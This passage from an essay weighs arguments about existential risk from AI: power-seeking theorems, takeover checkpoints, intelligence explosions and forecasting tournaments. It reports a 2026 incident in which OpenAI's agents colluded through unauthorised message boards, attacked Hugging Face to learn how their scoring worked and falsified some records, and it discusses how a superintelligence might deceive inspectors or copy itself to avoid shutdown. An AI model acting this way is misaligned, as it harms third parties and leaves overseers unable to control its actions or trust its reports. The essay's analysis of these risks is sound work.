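((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number below 1 by which the agent discounts each later step. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a very patient agent can expect about 0.50 per step after shutdown, 0.58 in the left-hand room and 0.67 in the right-hand one.

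Under the theorem's definition, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals. Thorstad's first objection is that this isn't the kind of power people fear, since the agent's goal might be to save the whales. The theorem is about agents that avoid shutdown, and an agent could resist being switched off without wanting to disempower everyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't prove it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

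The second objection is a thought experiment. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown position with "Dreamland", a large network of positions that an agent can move between but never leave. Each position is harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning the rewards will favour going there. If this predicted how an AI would behave, we could solve the problem of dangerous AI just by telling it about Dreamland, which seems implausible. A sensible reply is that a clever agent would notice that all the positions in Dreamland are much the same, and would treat them like a single shutdown position. But then we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of positions it can reach, as the argument about shutdown does.

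This is a good objection to the theorem, but it only slightly weakens Bostrom's simpler argument, which doesn't rely on counting. An agent with an unfinished task can't finish it in Dreamland, so it has the same reason to avoid going there as to avoid being switched off.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about the goals a real agent will have by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those numbers can be swapped on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of wicked combinations without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues' model does not include training, so it cannot show which goals training would produce. The argument therefore depends on Carlsmith's third premise, and on how reliably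 developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

GPT-4o's answer about cancer is evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do while working on a task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a case of agents working on a task. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studying how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

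OpenAI had given the agents computer-security exercises and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Of 533 agents that were communicating before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they expected it to help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

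This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o. His comparison with the bank works because most people's scruples stop them, but in July, the agents' ability to tell that the attack was wrong mostly didn't stop them from taking part.

The incident also supports a mild form of instrumental convergence. OpenAI had not asked the agents to gain access to another company's computers or to find allies, but they sought both to help them get a passing score. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators read were interested in tampering with those records. About 7% falsified some entries, in what seem to have been small tests. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but people would have relied on the same records.

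The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of this shows that they were trying to control humanity. Some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others, which is hard to explain as self-preservation. In Thorstad's terms, the attack is evidence for the second step, that agents will pursue power, but very little evidence for the third.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to answer such questions and to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. Without those answers, nobody can say whether the agents would have held back from a plan likely to kill people.

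There are other reasons for caution. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the case doesn't clearly fit a premise about systems that look attractive to use. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some cases, which may explain why they took on one another's projects so readily. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that these agents made mistakes and may have described the behaviour too charitably.

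People did contain the attack, which is the kind of correction Carlsmith hoped for. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. But OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems over the following days. Similar unauthorised message boards have turned up in incidents with other companies' agents, so the problem is not limited to one model.

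Someone might respond to all this by raising the probabilities of Carlsmith's first two premises to 95% and of alignment difficulty from 40% to 70%, which would bring the total to about 16%. If Thorstad had also persuaded her to lower the disempowerment premise from 40% to 5%, the total would be only 2%. The July attack is good evidence that companies struggle to control what their agents do. It is much weaker evidence about whether misbehaving agents could or would take over the world, and most of the difference between 16% and 2% depends on that question.

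### Could people stop it in time?

Many critics accept that an AI might want to take over but think people would have plenty of chances to prevent it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call these chances checkpoints in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They argue that a superintelligence would presumably understand that it depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, and so would try to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if machines ran all the mines, power plants, shipping and chip factories. That is a long way off because robotics is progressing much more slowly than software, and people could stop at any major step on the way. People could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

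One objection is that an AI could trick people into doing these things for it. Richards and colleagues answer that the best defence is to deal with the manipulation people already face, which they compare to training people to recognise fraudulent emails. Such training is worth having, but it might not help much against a system far more persuasive than any human fraudster.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument formally, with five checkpoints. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction, and whether to switch it off if it becomes a threat. If each checkpoint had an independent 50% chance of preventing disaster, only about 3% of potential disasters would get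 past all five. But the chances are probably not independent. A company racing a rival has a reason to ignore every checkpoint, and an AI that can deceive one group of inspectors may well be able to deceive the next.

Swoboda and colleagues think that four of the five checkpoints come too late, because a superintelligence would already exist. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into weapons systems, and store copies of itself in many places. If power grids and banks had come to depend on it, switching it off could also do enormous damage. They find the fifth checkpoint, the decision not to build a superintelligence, more promising. But people would have to recognise in time that a system would be dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's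 letter called for in 2023.

Their answer about the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeds people at planning, persuasion and nearly everything else will get past most human defences almost by definition. The systems Carlsmith describes might exceed people at only a few things. He stresses that even very capable systems would face serious obstacles, so switching them off or denying them resources might still work. The faster AI could improve itself, the less time people would have to deal with such systems before stronger ones arrived.

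Richards and colleagues' point about dependence has a different weakness. It suggests that an AI would keep people alive, at least for a while, but not that it would leave them in charge. Humans depend on wheat, for example, but still decide where it grows. An AI that needed human workers could rule them for as long as it needed them, which would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. People noticed the attack on Hugging Face and stopped it, and no superintelligence was involved. But according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. That was a warning sign two months before the attack, though it doesn't mean anyone at the company had noticed it by then. "Pacing the Frontier" called for governments to develop the tools for slowing down AI, which suggests its signatories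 didn't think the most promising checkpoint was ready to use.

### Would a world run by AI be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith gives 95% to his last premise, that humanity's disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. If digital minds matter morally, as Greaves and MacAskill think they probably would, a flourishing civilisation of AIs might have great value, so the premise is less obvious than it may seem.

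Carlsmith doubts one reason for optimism, the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds will come to want what is good. If somebody programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to decide that it should win or reduce poverty instead. He adds that intelligent humans have committed plenty of atrocities.

AIs could also have good lives without being especially virtuous. They might be conscious and enjoy what they do, or get most of what they want. Thorstad mentions several grounds for denying the premise, including the possibility that our successors would be wiser and more numerous than we are.

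Suppose a longtermist thinks there is a 30% chance that a civilisation of AIs would be as valuable as a human future, and a 70% chance that it would be worth nothing. On average, a takeover would then destroy 70% of the value of the future, so a 10% risk of takeover would be as bad as a 7% risk of extinction. That would hardly change her priorities. But if she thought there was a 30% chance that the AI civilisation would be ten times as valuable as a human future, because it would contain ten times as many happy minds, the expected value of a takeover would be three times that of human survival, and by adding up lives she would conclude that she should welcome it.

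The best reply is that humans could create those minds themselves. A surviving humanity might spend a century learning which systems are conscious and what makes their lives go well, and then share the future with them. If civilisation lasts as long as Greaves and MacAskill's longer estimates allow, a century's delay would lose very little value. The longtermist should therefore compare the takeover with a human future that might also contain vast numbers of digital minds, which makes the case for the takeover much weaker.

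People with person-affecting views can ignore most of this calculation, because they don't count creating happy people or happy AIs as a gain. They would consider a takeover that killed or enslaved everyone just as terrible however happy the AIs were.

Carlsmith thinks it might eventually be right to share power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, and he doesn't think humans have a deep right to keep power over AI. If such systems can suffer, training them, confining them and putting them to work might wrong them, and they might have a just claim to political rights. He sees this as another reason to get alignment right, since it is easier to justify working with a being that wants to help than forcing one that doesn't want to.

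People currently have very little idea how to tell which AI systems matter morally. Carlsmith wants humanity to understand this before deciding whether to give up control. A takeover would end human control before then, and if the AIs in charge turned out to feel nothing, there might be nobody left who cared or could do anything about it.

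## How fast could AI improve itself?

People have more time to correct mistakes if AI improves slowly. Suppose a company finds that its newest system has been deceiving inspectors. If the next system is two years away, engineers can look for the cause, rivals can check their own systems and governments can write rules. If AI can design a much more capable successor within weeks, the successor may be running before anyone knows what went wrong.

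Speed also affects how large a lead one company or country can gain. When progress is steady, a company six months ahead has a somewhat better product, and its rivals can still keep it in check. If progress sped up enormously, a six-month lead might equal decades of ordinary research. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every successor it helped to build. Larger jumps between releases would also leave people no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

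Some defences would fall behind even if AI helped both attackers and defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. This example comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

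### The singularity hypothesis

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for rapid self-improvement in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

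Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks the modern version of the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that AI systems will improve their own general intelligence. The second is that their intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. The third is that this growth will continue until it causes a radical break in history, after which humanity's fate will depend on machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

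The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expects such machines because he thinks an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

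Bostrom models the rate of progress as the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thinks the rise to superintelligence will very probably take between minutes and a few years.

These claims are much stronger than the claim that AI will keep improving quickly. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean any dramatic AI-driven speed-up that packs years of progress into months or less, which is weaker than what Thorstad argues against. Such a speed-up could happen and then stop long before machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

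### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and focuses on how fast it could grow after that. He thinks the hypothesis of rapid growth is so extraordinary that its defenders need many excellent reasons for it, and that people should give it a low probability until there are such reasons. Rapid growth often levels off. For example, world population grew so fast in the twentieth century that in a 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

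Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. AI researchers might have better memories than human ones, but they too would find new ideas increasingly hard to come by.

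A single bottleneck could also limit how fast AI improves. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations.

Physical limits are a related problem. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes the chips harder to cool. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Engineers may get around some of these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they try.

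Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

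Thorstad thinks Chalmers and Bostrom do little to overcome these objections. Chalmers's evidence is Alan Turing, who in Chalmers's view was only a little better than average at design, yet produced a computer when an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since Turing may have had more intelligent contemporaries who couldn't have designed a computer.

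Bostrom suggests that an AI could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress, running on better hardware, or benefiting from one brilliant programming insight. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but sees no reason why they should lead to superintelligence, and he thinks the third only restates the hope that a breakthrough will happen. Bostrom's steepest curve also assumes that computer systems have been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but chip companies had to increase their research effort enormously to keep up that pace, and doubling the number of transistors doesn't double a system's intelligence.

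These are good replies to the arguments for a sustained explosion, but they don't show how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is, which has to be measured.

### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

A simple equation shows what has to be measured. Let A stand for how good AI is at AI research, and suppose it improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^p.

Here k is a constant that sets the initial speed, and p is the strength of the feedback. Ord starts from the same equation, which economists often use. Better AI does more research, which raises p, but each further improvement is harder to find, which lowers it. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, so if p is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

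| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 23 years | 12 months | 16 days |
| All ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

AI contributes to its own improvement in all three columns, but progress accelerates in relative terms only in the last. In that column, any number of doublings fits into less than 3.5 years, so A becomes infinite in theory. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something would stop the process first, though possibly only after A had grown many thousandfold.

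Ord shows that A can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time one trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. A training run can currently take three months or more. The fifth doubling in the last column takes about as long as one such run, and every later doubling would have to be faster. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much shorter this can make it. A minimum generation time would rule out Bostrom's curve, but progress could still be fast. Even if every doubling took three months, A would grow sixteenfold in a year.

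The feedback might also weaken over time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and progress then slows until the other parts catch up. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. They also think AI might become extremely good at optimising code without improving as fast at messier work that matters to the wider economy.

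Economic models can produce explosive growth even with some bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and the simulation reached a singularity within six years. The result depends on their other assumptions and on full automation of software research, which companies have not achieved.

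### What companies and researchers measured in 2026

According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research they led.

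Yet Anthropic also reported, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks helps explain how both findings can be true. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long as before, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also helps with the rest, but people still have to check its work and wait for experiments.

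OpenAI's figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced one of the company's charts, in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This is a huge change in working habits, but it doesn't measure what the researchers discovered.

METR tried to measure results by studying a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to improve a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

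*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will be very useful at first and then nearly useless. An early burst of AI discoveries therefore doesn't show that they will continue.

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, came closest to measuring the whole loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests, and reason in three steps:

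1. A 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency.
3. To keep the loop going by itself, 0.065 points must therefore add at least 1% to research effort. That means a whole point must add about 15%.

They then estimate how much each point has actually raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. If each point had added 15%, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

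The feedback has probably been too weak to sustain an acceleration, but the margin is uncertain in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only 4.4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. If that is right and their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

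An average can also hide a recent change. If the first 12 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last four raised that to 4 times, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 28%. Nobody has published the figures needed to rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI.

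### The warning from Hinton, Bengio and colleagues

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026 (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026). Hilary Greaves is also a co-author.

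They agree that AI has not yet improved productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but they rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. They think newer systems are probably getting close, and they take seriously the possibility that companies will fully automate AI research within a few years. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips that one leading company already owns could do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

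Their main evidence about diminishing returns is a quantity they call r, roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 10% and efficiency by 15%, r is 1.5. After full automation, software that is 15% more efficient can run 15% more AI researchers on the same chips, so each round of progress makes the next one larger. An r above 1 therefore has the same effect as a p above 1 in the simple equation, although the two numbers measure different things.

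Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months of full automation. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

Several obstacles could slow AI's self-improvement. The few data available suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to that used in the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether it does. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory experiments. GPT-6 still fails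 some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

The Chinese journalist 董 reported in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Their change of mind deserves some weight because several of them can see what happens inside AI companies. But some also work for companies whose value depends on how powerful people expect AI to become.

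### How Thorstad's objections stand now

The new evidence weakens Thorstad's claim that the hypothesis deserves little credence for lack of evidence, at least for the milder kind of explosion. Companies now use machines every day to help design their successors, which Good could only imagine. But Thorstad mainly doubts that growth would continue through several orders of magnitude, and a few months of rising automation can't show that it would.

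Progress can continue even though ideas become harder to find. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, but chips kept improving on schedule because companies put in more effort. If AI supplied the effort, progress could speed up even as each discovery became harder, and the estimates of r suggest that it might.

The objection about bottlenecks has held up best. It fits Anthropic's experience, and Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence that developers could get round slow training runs or a shortage of computing power. The shortage could also have political causes. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

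Physical limits matter less at the start of an intelligence explosion than Thorstad suggests. Much of his evidence is about making better chips, whereas an explosion driven by software improvements would begin on chips that companies already have. Physical limits would still determine how far it could go.

Thorstad's point about slow gains from fast-growing resources also fits the new data. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to the capabilities index, however high the index already is. But their threshold for accelerating feedback already allows for this. Feedback can accelerate even when each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, provided every point adds enough to research. Thorstad has a stronger objection when he asks what it would mean for intelligence to grow a thousandfold. Ord makes a similar criticism of recent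 economic models, which he thinks describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out intelligence.

### AI risk without a singularity

Thorstad accepts that some arguments for existential risk from AI, including Carlsmith's, don't need the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks their proponents have more to prove without it. If AI improves gradually, several companies and countries will have powerful systems and people will have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could take over. If AI lacks almost magical powers, proponents have to explain how it could permanently disempower humanity through hacking, money and persuasion. And if the danger is far off, later generations may be richer and better informed, and today's safety research may not apply to the systems they use.

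The last of these points has weakened since he wrote, because companies already have agents that do research and break out of their test environments. The other two are still serious. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any intelligence explosion, but people stopped them. Other dangers, such as AI-assisted pandemics, AI-backed dictatorship and gradual disempowerment, don't require one system to outgrow all its rivals.

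The remaining risk depends on how dangerous gradual progress would be. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion this century, and thinks AI would cause an existential catastrophe in 30% of explosions and in 5% of futures without one. Her total risk from AI is 10%. If Thorstad persuades her to lower the chance of an explosion to 1%, the total falls to about 5%, which is still above Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. But if she put the risk from gradual progress at only 2%, the new total would be about 2.3%, and she would have to rank engineered pandemics above AI.

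## Can the probability estimates be trusted?

Every estimate of AI risk discussed so far is an educated guess. In a 2018 talk in London, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel told an audience of effective altruists that the published arguments behind such guesses were less convincing than many of his listeners assumed. He agreed that people should care about the long-term future and that AI would probably transform the world, but he wanted them to check their reasons before moving more money and careers into work on AI risk.

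### Garfinkel's measured scepticism

Garfinkel pointed out that a technology can change the world without anyone being able to direct the change. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the importance of industry could have done very little that would predictably make life better today. A longtermist needs an outcome that is still undecided and that will last once it is settled.

He examined three ways AI might do lasting harm. One was instability, since competition over AI might lead to a war between great powers. He found this plausible but barely researched, and he doubted that a medium-sized war would affect the distant future. Another was lock-in, but apart from choices about the major religions, few past decisions have settled anything for centuries, and it is hard to know what would be worth locking in. These reservations matter mainly to longtermists, since anyone who cares about people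 alive today has plenty of reason to fear a medium-sized war.

Garfinkel also doubted the usual story about AI accidents, in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than all others, its owner tells it to make paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to do so. Nearly all the published argument for this story came from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning. Garfinkel thought the story was hard to match to real machine learning, where developers shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming capable instead of giving a goal to a system that is already capable. Systems also learn things that nobody can specify precisely, such as how to recognise a face, so he didn't see why human preferences should be uniquely difficult to learn. Hardly any sceptical experts had written a detailed reply to the argument.

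He still thought AI safety was more promising than most causes, because there were plausible ways to help and probably fewer than a hundred people were working on it with the very long term in mind.

Since Garfinkel wrote, Carlsmith has set out the argument premise by premise without relying on a sudden jump, and Thorstad has criticised it in detail. Garfinkel's point about preferences has held up well, since language models learned a lot about human values from text. His complaint about toy examples is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, though that doesn't show that such an accident could end civilisation. His question about steering is still open, because the people who founded OpenAI out of fear of AGI also helped to start a race.

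Garfinkel also worried about the community itself, because AI is fun to talk about, an interest in it had become part of the culture, and sceptical researchers rarely took the time to push back. He suggested watching for "justification drift", in which people stay just as interested in a cause while their reasons for it change. Since 2018, the reasons have come to focus less on sudden jumps and more on competition, misuse and gradual disempowerment. This may be a healthy response to new technology, but someone who drops an argument that supplied half of her estimate should lower the estimate unless the new arguments make up the difference.

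### The tournament

Asking people outside a community is one way to get around its biases. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The other 80 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

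Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute could not reward people for correctly predicting extinction, so it rewarded them for good written arguments and for guessing what other participants would predict.

According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend effort hunting them down. More worried participants answered that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, that it might act first to avoid being switched off, and that it might need to succeed only once.

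The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures are from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the pathogen figures from Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

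| | Superforecasters | Experts on that threat |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction: nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction: engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe: AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe: engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters both rank AI as the largest extinction risk, even though the experts' figure is eight times the superforecasters'. People can therefore disagree widely about how high the risk is and still agree that AI is the largest. But the two groups disagree about which risk is most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The experts' medians put AI first again, while superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill that many people.

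For someone who counts only people alive today, whether the superforecasters' figures rank AI above nuclear weapons depends on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction. If each one kills 10% of eight billion people, expected deaths are about 44 million from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If each kills 20%, they are about 58 million from AI and 69 million from nuclear weapons. These estimates are rough because they rely on subtracting one median from another.

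The experts' column is weaker evidence for any ranking, because different people answered for each threat. About 30 experts answered on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and seven on pathogens. If specialists tend to see their own subject as the most dangerous, comparing their answers may reveal little about which threat is greatest. Williams writes that every group thought biological threats were the least likely to cause extinction, but the pathogen experts' 1% is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

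Ord's ranking of engineered pandemics as the second-largest risk also looks uncertain. He thought they were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, but the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

Hadshar reports that both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on any of the risks. They seem to have thought that AI was neglected, which can justify giving it the next dollar even if its risk is 0.38%.

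### Why the two sides stayed apart

Four months of discussion barely changed the participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they wouldn't soon be embarrassed if a distant forecast was wrong. The researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. That fits their explanation, but we would expect the same pattern from people who sincerely thought that dangerous AI was decades away.

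The most worried participants also overestimated how worried others were. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates themselves. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, put extinction from AI at 0.24% instead of 3%. Superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than experts did, but Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. That advantage doesn't necessarily make them better at forecasting AI risk.

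Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

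There are reasons to doubt both groups. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Commenters on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half the experts dropped out. People who volunteer to spend months arguing about extinction may find it more plausible than their colleagues do. The superforecasters had less of that bias, but many suspected that recent progress in AI was hype.

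Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They had several language models break speakers' arguments into premises and classify each as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and compared the arguments in pairs. The opposing sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

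The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from failures. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe forever is like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

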